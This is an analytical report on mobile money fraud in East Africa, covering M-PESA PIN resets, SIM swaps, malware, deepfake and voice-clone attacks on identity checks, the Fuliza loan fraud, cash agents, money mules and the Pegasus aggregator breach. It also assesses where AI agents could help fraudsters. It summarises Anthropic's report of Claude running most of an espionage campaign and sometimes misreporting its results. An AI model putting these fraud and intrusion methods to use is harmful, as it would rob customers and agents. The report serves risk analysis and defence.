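
One-time codes are more useful to a distant fraudster. If a customer reads a caller the code her bank texted her, the caller may be able to log in to her account from his own phone.

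A stranger can also receive someone's codes if the operator reassigns that person's old number to him. In March 2026 the High Court of Kenya barred the reassignment of dormant numbers without the owner's consent, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* (2026). A prisoner had brought the case, arguing that reassignment exposed former users' financial data. It is hard to target a chosen victim this way, because a new customer can't easily arrange to get a particular person's old number.

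### Resetting the PIN

A Safaricom customer who forgets her PIN can reset it from the text menu by dialing \*334#, entering her ID or passport number, and answering her security questions if she has set any. Someone who steals her phone can try the same thing. Her ID number isn't much of a secret, since she shows her ID to cash agents whenever she deposits or withdraws money.

After three attempts at this kind of reset, Safaricom bars the customer from trying again for seven days. It also refuses a reset if the customer has made a transaction in the past 24 hours or requested a SIM replacement in the past seven days.

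The 24-hour rule protects busy wallets best. By the figures given earlier, M-PESA's active customers in Kenya average about three transactions a day, although many people pay far less often. After a theft, the owner may be unable to transact, and the protection then runs out within a day. The seven-day rule gives the victim of a SIM swap a week to notice, unless a corrupt employee issues a start key.

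Customers who haven't set security questions, which are optional, must contact customer care and be vetted by staff. Safaricom's *M-PESA Account Management* calls this "dynamic vetting" but doesn't explain what staff ask. An AI agent would be more useful here than at the menu, because it could look up personal details and keep phoning until an employee accepted its answers, as the human callers in the Princeton SIM-swap study did. It's unclear whether Safaricom's staff would reset a PIN for someone calling from another number. If they wouldn't, the fraudster would again need the SIM.

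### Malware on Android phones

Malware that steals money usually reaches an Android phone as an app that the owner installs, perhaps thinking it offers loans. If the owner grants the permissions it asks for, the app may be able to read one-time codes in text messages, record the screen, or show a false login page on top of a real one. With enough control, it can also press buttons on the screen itself.

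A basic phone can't run such an app, which protects many people who pay by USSD. People who use USSD on an Android phone are less safe, because malware may be able to read the USSD menu too.

There is little evidence on how often this happens in East Africa. INTERPOL reports that trojans (malware disguised as useful software) barely affect the region, and suggests that criminals there prefer mobile money fraud. The data appear to come from the security company TrendAI, whose products can detect malware only on devices where they are installed. Few market traders are likely to pay for security software on their phones, so the low figure may partly reflect who buys the software.

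INTERPOL also reports a 62% rise in African data on dark-web forums, including mobile money account details and SIM card PINs. It lists compromised mobile apps, data breaches and phishing among the sources.

AI can help criminals write malware, but INTERPOL's main example, PromptLock, is ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. INTERPOL notes that PromptLock is still an academic concept. An AI model that can operate apps might also let malware navigate an unfamiliar banking app. Thieves who target only M-PESA would gain less, because they can write a fixed script for that one app.

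### Stolen app logins

Safaricom launched a new app, My OneApp, in April 2026 and planned to retire its separate M-PESA and MySafaricom apps within six months, according to TechCabal's *Safaricom updates My OneApp to support Airtel, roaming users* (2026). Most M-PESA customers don't use an app.

Those customers could still have their logins stolen. If the app asked only for a phone number, a PIN and a one-time code, a fraudster could install it on his own phone and log in as someone who had only ever used the text menu.

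My OneApp uses SIM binding to prevent account takeover. According to TechCabal, the app is tied to the physical SIM in the phone, and the first login requires a check against Safaricom's network. A fraudster who has tricked a victim into revealing her PIN and code still doesn't have her SIM, and an AI agent that collected thousands of logins would need the SIM for each account.

SIM binding also locked out honest customers. Some people with two SIM cards couldn't log in, and people abroad had to buy roaming data to reactivate the app. In May 2026 Safaricom began accepting logins over Wi-Fi and rival networks. It isn't clear whether the first login on a new phone still needs Safaricom's network. If it doesn't, the app's security depends on what Safaricom checks instead.

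Business Daily tested the updated app and found that it also accepts a face or fingerprint for payments (*Safaricom opens M-Pesa app access to diaspora, rival network users*). This helps against someone who has watched a customer type her PIN. But a thief who knows the phone's passcode may be able to add his own fingerprint, unless the app detects the change. Khusoko reports that the app also offers PIN recovery but does not say which checks the app makes first.

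| Way into the wallet | Customers who use only USSD | App users | What the fraudster needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIN given to a caller | Exposed | Exposed | The SIM or control of the number |
| PIN reset | Exposed | Exposed | The SIM, an ID number and any security answers |
| Malware | Exposed only if they have a smartphone | Exposed | An owner who installs it and grants permissions |
| Stolen app login | Exposed if SIM binding fails | Exposed if SIM binding fails | A PIN or code, and a way around the SIM check |

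### Checking faces and documents

Services that open accounts remotely often ask for a selfie and a photo of an identity document. Software reads the document, may look up its number in a government database, and measures how closely the selfie matches the official photo. Many services add a liveness test, such as asking the customer to turn their head, to check that a real person is in front of the camera.

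A fraudster can attack the face check by holding a picture, mask or screen up to the camera, known as a presentation attack. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds false video directly into the software. TechMoran's *East Africa Grapples with Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and ‘Execution Gap’* describes criminals doing this with emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer. Injection suits AI agents better because nobody has to stand in front of a camera.

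AI can produce a convincing picture of an identity card, but if the mobile money service looks up the card's number in the government's database, the fraudster needs a real person's details. Combining those details with an invented face makes a synthetic identity, which works if the service only compares the applicant's selfie with the card. If the service compares the selfie with the government's own photo, the fraudster needs a fake video of the real person, which AI can make from ordinary photographs.

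M-PESA registration is less exposed to injected video because new customers register in person. A fraudster using an AI-generated ID card would have to print a convincing physical copy. It may be easier to find a cash agent who skips the check or takes part in the fraud.

### Voiceprints

Safaricom also lets customers identify themselves by voice through a service called Jitambulishe, Swahili for "identify yourself". To enrol, a customer calls Safaricom, keys in an ID number and says "At Safaricom my voice is my password", or a Swahili equivalent, three times.

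According to Safaricom's *Jitambulishe* help page, customers can use their voice to get an M-PESA PIN or start key, or to replace a SIM, but only after further vetting by the company. Basic enrolment lets them unlock an M-PESA account or check a balance. The page has no date, and it isn't clear whether Safaricom still accepts a voiceprint for a new PIN in late 2026. Safaricom's separate instructions for resetting a PIN mention security questions and customer care, but not voice.

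A fixed phrase makes an attack easier, because a fraudster can record the customer saying it and play it back. Asking for random words would stop a simple recording but not a cloned voice, which can produce any words. If the extra vetting only confirms who enrolled, a later caller could still use a clone.

No one has published a test of cloned voices against Jitambulishe. The listening experiment described earlier doesn't show how the system would perform, because it tested people, and software may be better or worse than people at detecting clones. Safaricom could find out by enrolling volunteers, cloning their voices from short recordings and using the clones to call the system over ordinary phone lines. It would need to report how often the system accepted a clone and how often it rejected the real person.

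The risk also depends on whether the operator or the customer makes the call. GSMA's *Raising your voice* describes an industry trial in which a customer requested a PIN reset by text or USSD, and the system then called her phone to check her voice. A fraudster with a cloned voice would still have needed her phone or control of her number. That safeguard is hard to use for SIM replacement, because a customer who has lost her SIM must call from another phone. A good clone could then be enough to get a replacement SIM, unless the operator asks for further proof of identity.

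Enrolment can be a weak point too. In GSMA's *Mobile based voice biometric identity*, a writer who tried the service had to enter her M-PESA PIN to enrol. Safaricom's help page doesn't list that step. If the company doesn't require it, someone with a customer's phone and ID number might be able to enrol their own voice. They would still need to pass the further vetting to get a start key for the customer's wallet.

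### What sellers of identity checks count

Most figures on AI-generated identities in Africa come from companies that sell protection against them. One of these companies, Smile ID, reported 100,000 injection attempts a month across Africa in 2025, according to TechMoran. It also reported that attempts using deepfakes (AI-generated faces or voices) rose 317% in Tanzania over the past year.

These figures count only the attempts that Smile ID recognised, so a fake that passed every check wouldn't be included. TechMoran doesn't give the total number of checks, so 100,000 could be a large or a tiny share of them. A company that gains customers will also see more attempts even if fraud isn't becoming more common, and a 317% rise could start from a handful of cases. At least one other number in the article appears to be wrong. It gives KSh 29.9 billion as Kenya's cybercrime losses for all of 2025,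 but that matches GeoPoll's estimate for three months.

Smile ID found that more than 160,000 fraudulent attempts used just 100 faces. That averages 1,600 attempts per face, and some faces appeared over 12,000 times. This suggests that the fraudsters used automation or large organised teams, but didn't take full advantage of AI, which can generate a new face for every attempt. Reused faces are the easiest to trace, however, so other fraudsters may have used new faces and escaped notice.

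Repeated attempts can defeat even a fairly accurate check. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 1,000, three attempts have a 0.3% chance of success, while 1,600 attempts have an 80% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because a service can block a face it has already rejected. But the calculation shows why services should limit attempts, especially when software can make them at almost no cost.

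INTERPOL's statements about synthetic identities also rely on companies that sell identity checks. Citing Sumsub, it writes that identity theft shifted towards synthetic identities in 2025 and names Tanzania as one of three fraud hotspots. It cites Smile ID for a sevenfold rise in African deepfake incidents during 2024. In INTERPOL's own survey, identity theft and financial fraud together made up 14% of reported cybercrime cases, but the survey doesn't count synthetic identities separately.

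Independent tests of the face and document checks used in East Africa would be more useful than further counts of rejected attempts. A company can reject more fakes by making its check stricter, but it will also reject more honest customers with worn cards or poor cameras. Outsiders can't tell whether a check has improved unless the company publishes both how often it accepts fakes and how often it rejects honest customers.

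### The Fuliza fraud

The best-documented case of false accounts in Kenya is the fraud against Fuliza, the M-PESA overdraft. Police announced the arrest of eight men in February 2023. According to the police statement published by KICTANet, one of them, suspected of having access to Kenya's national identity registry, created false ID numbers and used them to register SIM cards. He then allegedly sold the lines to the others, who used one identity for five lines. They took out small loans and repaid them until Fuliza raised their credit limits, then borrowed as much as they could and threw the SIM cards away.

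Abuya (2023), in *Scammers Breached National Registration Bureau to Fraudulently Register SIM Cards*, reports that the men also had access to cash agents, who can legally register SIM cards. Police said the group registered some lines as cash agents' lines so that money moving into their bank accounts would look like float. Officers seized thousands of SIM cards, 14 handsets for registering M-PESA customers, more than 40 phones, more than 1,000 registration forms and more than 200 bank cards.

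The fraud came to light because the loans went unpaid. Fuliza's managers noticed an unusual rise in borrowing and couldn't reach the borrowers, whose phones were off. The Standard's *Fuliza gang in Sh449m heist to lose property* names NCBA, one of the banks behind Fuliza, as the lender that noticed, and puts the theft at KSh 449.6 million. The police bank fraud unit received a report in August 2022, about seven months after the January surge in loans. The identity checks at registration evidently didn't stop the group, perhaps because its members had the registration handsets and could do the checks themselves.

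The High Court of Kenya's *Asset Recovery Agency v Rono & 6 others* (2024) very likely concerns the same fraud rather than a second one. Four of the seven men in the case share names with men arrested in 2023, and the loans again date from January 2022. The state agency that recovers criminal assets asked the court to confiscate the men's vehicles, and the judge ordered them to forfeit six cars and five motorcycles.

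The judgment differs from the police statement on two details. An investigator told the court that the group had registered over 19,000 SIM cards, far fewer than the 123,000 police had reported. He also said that the ID numbers belonged to real people who knew nothing about the scheme, whereas police had described falsified numbers. A real ID number would probably pass a database check more easily, and it would also leave an innocent person with a debt.

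The two counts of SIM cards may measure different things. Police counted new numbers that joined Fuliza and borrowed in January 2022, while the court heard about lines that investigators had linked to this group. KSh 449.6 million is about KSh 3,700 per line if there were 123,000 lines, and about KSh 23,700 if there were 19,000. The smaller amount is more plausible for numbers that had joined Fuliza that month, since they had little time to build a credit limit. The larger amount would fit lines that the group had used for longer, and the bank records suggest that its activity began in early 2021.

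Three of the men's accounts at Family Bank received about KSh 5.2 billion in total, more than eleven times what Fuliza reportedly lost. That total may count the same money more than once, as the men may have borrowed, repaid and borrowed again, but the judgment doesn't explain the difference. The Standard reports deposits of KSh 3.1 million and KSh 1.7 million in the two largest accounts, which is a thousand times too low. The largest account received about 97,000 deposits, and the judgment describes typical deposits of KSh 22,000 to KSh 100,000, so the total must have run to billions.

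The judgment is weaker evidence than a criminal conviction. The court only had to decide what was more likely than not, and five of the seven men filed no response. The other two said they had bought their vehicles with income from farming and small businesses, but the judge found they hadn't proved it.

### Which steps an AI agent could do

The group had to keep track of thousands of lines, each with its own PIN, credit limit and repayment date. An ordinary script could do most of this work, since borrowing and repaying follow fixed rules. The police did not say in their statement whether the group used one. An AI agent would be more useful than a script when something unexpected happened, such as a failed payment or a call from the lender.

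| Step | What an AI agent could do | What the group would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Getting ID numbers | Sort and match leaked records | A leak or someone with access to the registry |
| Registering lines | Fill in customers' details | SIM cards, registration handsets and a willing cash agent |
| Raising credit limits | Schedule loans and repayments | SIM cards connected to the network, and money for repayments |
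| Dealing with the lender | Answer calls as the borrower | Lines that stay switched on |
| Moving the money | Keep track of transfers | Receiving wallets, bank accounts and people to collect cash |

Registration would have been the hardest step to speed up. If the group had registered all 123,000 lines in January 2022 on the 14 seized handsets, each handset would have handled about 280 lines a day, or one every two and a half minutes over a twelve-hour day. The group may have started earlier or had help from cash agents. With 19,000 lines, each handset would have handled only about 44 a day. An AI agent could enter the details faster, but each line would still need its own SIM and an authorised handset.

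Fraudsters were still collecting SIM cards in bulk in September 2025, when police arrested two men in western Kenya and seized 5,000 Safaricom cards, according to K24 Digital's *DCI nab 2 in M-Pesa fraud, seize 5,000 Safaricom SIM cards* (2025). Cards are bulkier than data, and police can find them in a house search.

A lower limit on lines per person would also make this fraud harder. At five lines per identity, 123,000 lines require 24,600 identities. Safaricom's help page now lists a limit of two M-PESA lines per customer, not the five mentioned earlier, so one of the published limits may be out of date. At two lines per identity, the fraud would require 61,500 identities. AI can generate that many names and faces quickly, but if the operator checks each identity against the national registry, the group would still have to steal 61,500 real ID numbers or bribe someone to add false ones.

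## Cash agents, money mules and withdrawal

After stealing mobile money, a thief still has to spend it, move it to a bank or withdraw it as cash. Cash agents handle the withdrawals, and they register many of the phone lines and wallets that fraudsters use. Some help thieves on purpose, some skip checks to keep customers happy, and many lose money to fraud themselves. An AI agent can give instructions at this stage, but a person has to collect the cash.

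### What commission rewards

About 11 million cash agents worldwide were active each month in 2025, according to Storchi. They earn commission on the deposits and withdrawals they handle. *Randomized Entry* (Annan, 2025) puts the official fee in Ghana at about 1% of a transaction, of which the operator keeps 60% and the cash agent 40%. The average cash agent there made a profit of about $2 a day, so even small dishonest gains are worthwhile to them.

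A cash agent's commission often rises in steps with the size of the transaction. In an example from Wambugu, a deposit of $250 earns the cash agent $2, while two deposits of $125 earn $1.50 each, so a cash agent who blames a "technical limit" and splits the deposit makes an extra dollar. A cash agent who persuades a customer to withdraw $150.10 instead of $150 raises the commission from 45 to 70 cents.

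Cash agents can also invent customers. They register wallets in false names, deposit electronic money from their own float, move it between the wallets, withdraw it at their own shop and start again. No cash changes hands. Whether this pays depends on the fees:

profit per round = deposit commission + withdrawal commission − fees the invented customer pays

When a cash agent withdraws $100 from an invented customer's account at Ghana's rates, the account pays a $1 fee and the agent gets 40 cents of it back as commission. Depositing and then withdrawing the money is profitable only if the deposit earned more than 60 cents. An operator can make the scheme unprofitable by keeping deposit commission below its own share of the withdrawal fee. An AI agent might hide the scheme for longer by giving the invented customers believable habits, but it can't make each round more profitable.

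Wambugu's respondents named commission fraud more often than any other fraud by cash agents (84%). Operators bear most of the cost, but the false wallets used in this fraud can also receive stolen money.

False registration of phone lines came up less often (61%), but it helps thieves more. In one version, a cash agent tells a customer that her registration failed and asks her to scan her fingerprint again, then uses each extra scan to register another number. The extra lines pass the biometric check because the fingerprint is real, so a fraudster who buys them doesn't need a deepfake or a stolen ID card.

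A shop with plenty of notes but little electronic float also has a reason to welcome a large withdrawal and ask few questions about it.

### How often cash agents overcharge

Operators set the prices, but many customers don't know them. *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information* (Annan, 2023) reports a study in which trained local people in rural Ghana made real transactions and compared what they paid with the official price. According to J-PAL's *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana*, cash agents overcharged on 22% of 663 transactions, but customers believed the share was 59%.

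Annan then divided 130 local markets at random into four groups. Customers in one group learned the official prices, those in another got a free phone number for reporting misconduct, those in a third got both, and those in the fourth, the comparison group, got neither. The researchers also told cash agents what their customers now knew. Overcharging fell by 21 percentage points on average, from 29% in the comparison group. The combined programme worked best. Cash agents in the same markets whom the researchers hadn't approached also overcharged less.

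The second experiment tested competition. Annan worked with two Ghanaian providers to add one or three new cash agents to localities chosen at random from the 136 in the study. Overcharging fell by about half. The new agents overcharged less than the established agents around them, who overcharged less than agents in localities with no newcomers.

Both experiments suggest that cash agents behave better when customers can report them or go to a competitor. This may not hold for withdrawals of stolen money, because a thief, unlike an overcharged customer, wants a careless agent. More competition also gives the thief more shops to try.

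Similar work in East Africa found that cash agents overcharged more often in Uganda than in Tanzania. For *Transaction Cost Index* (Adams, Annan and colleagues, 2025), local mobile money users made about 1,540 visits to agents in each country in late 2023. Agents overcharged on 12.1% of transactions in Uganda and 0.3% in Tanzania. In the project's first year, the rates were 19% in Uganda and 7% in Tanzania, according to Innovations for Poverty Action (2025), the research organisation that ran it.

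The drop doesn't show that cash agents became more honest, because the two years' data were collected differently. The first-year figures combine customer interviews with visits by professional shoppers, while the second-year figures rely on people who lived nearby. A cash agent may be more careful with a neighbour than with a stranger. Annan cites a survey in which 3% of consumers in Kenya reported overcharging, compared with 33% in Uganda, but those are customers' own reports rather than test purchases.

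In the project's second year, newer cash agents overcharged on 8.2% of transactions, compared with 3.4% for established agents. This is the opposite of the Ghanaian result. The figures combine data from Uganda, Tanzania and Bangladesh, so the gap may partly reflect which country had the most new agents.

### Identity checks at the counter

Customers must show identification to withdraw cash, which should make withdrawal the riskiest step for a thief, but cash agents don't always enforce the rule. In interviews for *The Role of User-Agent Interactions on Mobile Money Practices* (2023), people in Kenya and Tanzania described cash agents who relaxed the check for customers they knew. Some customers used another person's ID or had someone vouch for them. The interviews can't show how common this is, but 73% of Wambugu's respondents listed failures to follow know-your-customer (KYC) rules among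 the frauds by cash agents.

Many of these customers are probably honest people who forgot a card or are collecting money for a sick relative, but a thief can use the same favours. Wambugu describes "remote withdrawals", in which the wallet's owner starts the transaction from elsewhere and another person collects the cash. This could let a thief keep control of the wallet while a money mule visits the shop.

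Bribery may also be cheap. A bribe of one percent on a KSh 100,000 withdrawal is KSh 1,000 (about $8), roughly four days' profit for the average cash agent in Annan's Ghanaian study. A cash agent who accepts still risks losing their business, and an AI agent that offers the bribe by text leaves a written record.

### Cash agents as victims

Cash agents attract fraudsters because they hold more money than most of their customers. CGAP's *Fraud in Mobile Financial Services* (2017) cites 2015 surveys in which 53% of cash agents in Uganda and 42% in Tanzania had experienced fraud within the past year. The surveys are too old to be more than weak evidence of the current rate, but the methods are still familiar. Callers posed as operator staff to get into the agent's float account, and customers deposited counterfeit notes. Other customers withdrew cash and then asked the operator to reverse the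 transaction, claiming the agent had never paid them.

Before some of these calls, fraudsters visit the shop posing as inspectors. While the attendant is distracted, they save their own number in the shop's phone under the operator's name, so that name appears on the screen when they call later. An AI agent could make the call, but a person has to visit the shop first.

According to CGAP, operators in East Africa brought fraud against cash agents under control by restricting the phones used for the till, for example by blocking calls and texts from outside the company. Blocking stops an AI caller as effectively as a human one. It should also stop forged texts confirming a withdrawal that never happened, which a busy attendant might accept without checking the shop's balance. It doesn't protect the attendant's personal phone.

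It also does not stop robbers. In May 2026, robbers took KSh 169,000 from an attendant at an M-PESA shop in Katangi, east of Nairobi. Police later arrested three suspects and recovered a till phone that the attendant identified, according to Capital FM's *Suspects Behind Mpesa Shop Robbery Arrested in Katangi* (2026).

### The Marsabit arrests

An attack on a cash agent can depend heavily on people. In Marsabit in 2026, a group allegedly tricked an attendant into handing over the shop's M-PESA SIM card. Dawan Africa (2026) reports that the group then carried out an unauthorised SIM swap and took more than KSh 1.2 million from the linked bank account. Detectives acting on intelligence stopped all eight suspects in one car at the Merille Barrier.

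It is unclear why thieves who already had the SIM card would need the network to issue another. They may have swapped the card by hand for a worthless one so the attendant wouldn't notice the theft. In either case, the largest loss came from the bank account, not the cash in the drawer. A cash agent who links the shop's line to a bank account gives anyone who controls the line access to the savings in that account.

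Police say some members of such groups distract the cash agent while others take over the line. Both jobs require people in the shop. An AI agent could have helped choose the shop or move the money afterwards, but neither task explains why the group allegedly needed eight people. If they had shared the money equally, each would have received about KSh 150,000 ($1,150). Travelling together also made them easier to catch, and they had to drive past a police barrier, which a caller in another country would not have to do.

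### Money mules and receiving wallets

Stolen money is easy to find if it stays in the first wallet it reaches. A thief can send it on within seconds, but each wallet has a cap, so a large theft needs several wallets. Some are in false names. Wambugu says fraudsters mostly use lines registered with forged identities to move money out quickly, before the operator has finished checking the details.

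Other wallets belong to money mules. There is little published research on how fraudsters recruit them in East Africa. In other regions, recruiters often advertise easy jobs "processing payments", or pay students to use their accounts. Some victims of romance scams also pass on money as a favour to a partner they have met only online. With mobile money, a recruiter only needs to ask someone to receive a transfer, withdraw it and keep a share.

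People can also become mules without knowing it. A thief may send stolen money to a stranger, say it was a mistake, and ask her to "return" it to a different number. Unlike in the usual "sent by mistake" scam, the money does arrive. If she sends it on, her name is on both transfers, and she may have to explain them to the police.

Recruiting mules suits AI agents because it is mostly conversation. An AI agent could contact thousands of people, answer their questions and collect the numbers of those who agree. It could then track each wallet's remaining limit, divide the stolen money among them and tell each mule when to go to a shop. There is no public evidence that anyone in East Africa uses AI agents this way.

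Money mules are a weak point for fraudsters, who have to trust them with the money. A mule who receives KSh 100,000 can keep it, and a recruiter who knows her only through messages can do little about it. An AI agent could test each mule with small amounts and drop the dishonest ones, but it would lose the money they kept. Local gangs have an advantage because they know where their mules live. Threats sent by software are probably less convincing, although a gang could use an AI agent and still make threats in person.

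### How quickly people can withdraw the cash

Even legitimate withdrawals often fail. In the second year of the *Transaction Cost Index*, shoppers in Tanzania found the cash agent present on 85% of visits, and when the agent was present, 77% of transactions succeeded. In rural Uganda, only 52% of all attempts succeeded. The amounts were small, about $4 in Tanzania, so a thief trying to withdraw a hundred times as much would presumably fail more often.

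Innovations for Poverty Action's *Measuring the True Cost of Digital Financial Services in Tanzania* (2025) found that transactions failed most often because the cash agent didn't serve the customer's network or couldn't complete a transfer to another one. A shortage of cash or float was the second most common reason. But cash agents in the study had an average of 14 other agents within 200 metres, and about 10 even in rural areas, so a mule who fails at one can often try another nearby. On that basis, a successful transaction took about 10 minutes.

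These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people a thief needs:

people needed = (amount stolen ÷ cash per visit) × minutes per visit ÷ minutes available

Suppose each shop can pay out KSh 169,000, the amount stolen in Katangi, and the thief wants to finish within an hour, before the operator can freeze the money:

| Amount stolen | Wallets needed at KSh 500,000 each | Shop visits | People needed to finish in an hour |
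|---|---|---|---|
| KSh 1 million | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| KSh 10 million | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| KSh 100 million | 200 | 592 | 99 |

This estimate is optimistic for the thief because it combines Kenyan amounts with Tanzanian waiting times for small transactions, and because many shops hold less cash than the one in Katangi. Halving the cash per visit doubles the number of people needed.

The table suggests that the need to withdraw cash does little to stop a single theft of KSh 1 million, but limits large operations much more. An AI agent can save time by sending mules to different shops so that they don't empty the same drawer, but collecting ten times as much cash in the same hour still takes about ten times as many people. Each additional mule wants a share and is another person police can question.

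Police can also seize cash as evidence. Sakwa (2026) reports in *Four Chinese Nationals in Custody Over SIM-Swap Fraud* that police in Kenya seized KSh 1.1 million in notes and dozens of SIM cards when they arrested four people over alleged SIM-swap fraud in September 2026.

### Exits that don't need cash

Thieves increasingly have ways to take money out other than withdrawing cash. Storchi reports that cash withdrawals made up 16% of the value of mobile money transactions worldwide in December 2025, while transfers to banks and payments to merchants made up 8% each. Merchant payments grew by 42% in 2025, with most of the growth in East Africa.

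A transfer to a bank avoids the cash agent's limited float. In Kenya, a thief could empty a full wallet into a bank account in two transfers, and an AI agent with access to the wallet could do it without a person present. But the thief must recruit an account owner who has passed the bank's identity checks or get a false account past them, and someone may still have to withdraw the cash from an ATM. Bank transfers therefore spare the thief many visits to shops but require a smaller number of usable accounts.

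A thief can cash out through merchants in two ways. He can buy goods that are easy to resell, such as phones, although someone has to collect them, or he can pay a dishonest merchant for goods that don't exist and get most of the money back later. Wambugu describes fraudsters who register merchant accounts under false details to receive payments directly. Among the providers that Storchi surveyed, the number of registered merchant accounts grew by an average of 41% between September 2024 and June 2025. Most of the new merchants are surely honest. However, a large payment to a busy shop looks less unusual than the same payment to a private wallet.

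Cryptocurrency probably does the most to weaken the limit that cash withdrawal places on fraud. A thief can buy it from a private seller who accepts mobile money, then send it abroad within minutes. An AI agent could find sellers, agree on prices and make the payments, so neither the thief nor a recruited mule would have to visit a shop to withdraw cash. The seller unknowingly becomes a mule and is left with stolen money that they may have to explain to the police.

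Buying cryptocurrency with stolen mobile money has limits too. Sellers' wallets have the same caps as everyone else's, trading platforms may check identities, and experienced sellers may refuse payments from a wallet whose name doesn't match the buyer's. A thief who wants to move KSh 100 million in a day would need at least 400 payments of KSh 250,000, the most M-PESA allows at once, to 200 sellers whose wallets were empty that morning. It isn't known how much stolen mobile money leaves East Africa as crypto. Kenya's cybercrime committee counted 12 cryptocurrency cases in 2026, but they were classified by type of scheme, which doesn't show where the money went.

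## Attacks on operator systems and on AI assistants that can pay

Some thefts don't require deceiving a customer. A thief who breaks into the computers that carry payment orders between banks and operators can credit his own wallets, although he still has to withdraw the money. Intruders stole millions of dollars this way in Uganda in 2020. A newer possibility is misleading an AI assistant that has permission to pay for its user. That is mostly a risk for the next few years, because the assistants that East African operators offer today can do little without the customer's approval.

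### What an aggregator does

An aggregator is a company that connects to banks and mobile money operators and passes payment orders between them. If ten banks want their customers to be able to send money to wallets at three operators, connecting every bank to every operator takes 30 links, each with its own software, contract and passwords. With an aggregator, each bank and operator needs only one link, for a total of 13. Lenders, online shops and international money transfer services use aggregators for the same reason.

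When a customer moves KSh 5,000 from her bank account to her wallet, the bank debits her account and sends an order to the aggregator, which forwards it to the operator. The operator credits her wallet within seconds. It doesn't see her log in to her bank, so it trusts the order because it came over the aggregator's connection with the right credentials. An intruder who can send orders from inside the aggregator can therefore impersonate any company that uses the aggregator.

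Aggregators can be very large. PawaPay, which works across Africa, has processed three billion mobile money transactions, the latest billion in under nine months (Jaiyeola, 2026, *PawaPay hits 3 billion transactions as merchant payments surge*). It averaged at least 3.6 million transactions a day over that period, so a few thousand false orders would be easy to miss.

### The Pegasus breach

On Saturday, 3 October 2020, thieves got into the systems of Pegasus Technologies, an aggregator in Kampala that, according to MyJoyOnline, connected phone companies, banks and money transfer services. Quartz, citing local newspapers, reports that the thieves instructed banks to transfer money to the phone companies, which then paid it out as mobile money to the thieves' roughly 2,000 SIM cards around the country.

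The money apparently came from the companies, not from customers' wallets. MTN Uganda's *MTN clarifies on the incident related to it’s mobile money services* (2020) says that the breach affected transfers from banks to wallets, that no customer lost any of their balance, and that deposits, withdrawals and payments between people kept working. MTN had an interest in reassuring its customers, but its account fits the method Quartz describes.

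The disruption spread well beyond Pegasus. MTN and Airtel suspended transfers between their networks, and Stanbic Bank and Bank of Africa suspended transactions with the phone companies. The disruption also affected Sendwave, a service for sending money from abroad. It spread this far partly because the market was so concentrated. MTN and Airtel together had about 90% of Uganda's mobile money customers, and both kept their escrow accounts, which hold the money behind customers' balances, at Stanbic, according to Technext (2020).

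Estimates of the loss differ. Quartz reports at least $3.2 million. Technext repeats unconfirmed reports that Airtel lost over 1.5 billion Ugandan shillings and MTN about twice as much, roughly $1.2 million in total. Banks may have lost the rest, or one of the estimates may be wrong. If the larger estimate is right, the break-in took more than a quarter as much as all the cybercrime losses Ugandan police counted in 2019 ($11 million).

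Breaking into one company saved the thieves from deceiving thousands of customers, but they still had to collect 2,000 SIM cards and find people to use them to withdraw the money. Spread over those cards, $3.2 million is $1,600 a card. At the amount per visit assumed in the previous section, withdrawing it all would take more than 2,400 trips to cash agents.

Pegasus remains the clearest example from the region, and later intrusions have hit other kinds of company. *The Hackers Are Coming for Africa's Critical Infrastructure* (Musoke, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the ransomware group Qilin claimed to have breached Uganda's state electricity transmission company and taken contracts, identity documents and financial statements. The claimed breach didn't involve payments.

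Newer figures from Ugandan banks combine intrusion with other fraud. *Uganda Records 6,533 Cyber and Fraud Incidents, Losses Hit Shs24bn* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the Uganda Bankers' Association counted 6,533 incidents from January to August 2026, with 24 billion shillings lost out of 68 billion at risk. The average loss was about 3.7 million shillings, or roughly $1,000, per incident. The association's list of threats includes wallet fraud, compromised digital channels and abuse of internal controls, and any of them could account for most of the total.

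Companies that share an aggregator could prepare for a breach by rehearsing one together, including who decides to cut which connection. Only 29% of East African organisations run such crisis exercises, although 74% call cyber risk a top priority, according to TechCabal Insights' *459M mobile money accounts, 48% share of identity attacks* (2026). Smartcomply, which co-produced the research, sells cybersecurity software and has a commercial interest in readers worrying about this gap.

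### AI agents as intruders

An intruder has to map a company's systems, find a weakness, obtain passwords and reach the target machine. Skilled people used to do all of this by hand or with narrow tools. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, describes a group that used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty organisations, including banks. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. The attackers got into a small number of the targets.

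The AI sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic's account is hard for outsiders to check because it doesn't name the victims, but the company could draw on its own usage logs.

Government testing supports the same conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that AI models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. Both publications are about a year old, and the best models have improved a great deal since.

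Tim Theuri, the security chief of M-PESA Africa, told TechCabal Insights that AI has made attacks easier to carry out. INTERPOL describes ransomware linked to Qilin as "AI-driven" but doesn't say how much of the work AI does in those attacks. Musoke doesn't mention AI when describing the Ugandan breach.

In a repeat of the Pegasus theft, an AI agent could plausibly do most of the work up to the false payment orders, but it couldn't register 2,000 SIM cards or carry the cash away. Stealing data may suit AI agents better than stealing money, because no one has to withdraw cash at a shop. Data breaches made up 11% of the cybercrime cases that African countries reported to INTERPOL for 2025. Stolen customer lists could also provide targets for the scam calls described earlier.

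### Collusion by staff

In 2024 Equity Bank, one of Kenya's largest, lost KSh 1.5 billion in what news outlets first called a sophisticated hack. According to TechCabal's *Kenya’s central bank blames hackers for mobile banking fraud*, investigators later alleged that employees had worked with property developers and lawyers to drain a salary account through thousands of small transfers that looked like wages.

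The Equity loss is almost as large as the KSh 1.59 billion in fraud losses that Kenya's central bank recorded across all banks in 2024. If the central bank included it in full, the other 352 cases cost only about KSh 90 million in total. That would be surprising, since the central bank put KSh 811 million under mobile banking alone. It may have counted part of the Equity loss under mobile banking or left some of it out. Either way, the 2024 total could be a very poor measure of hacking.

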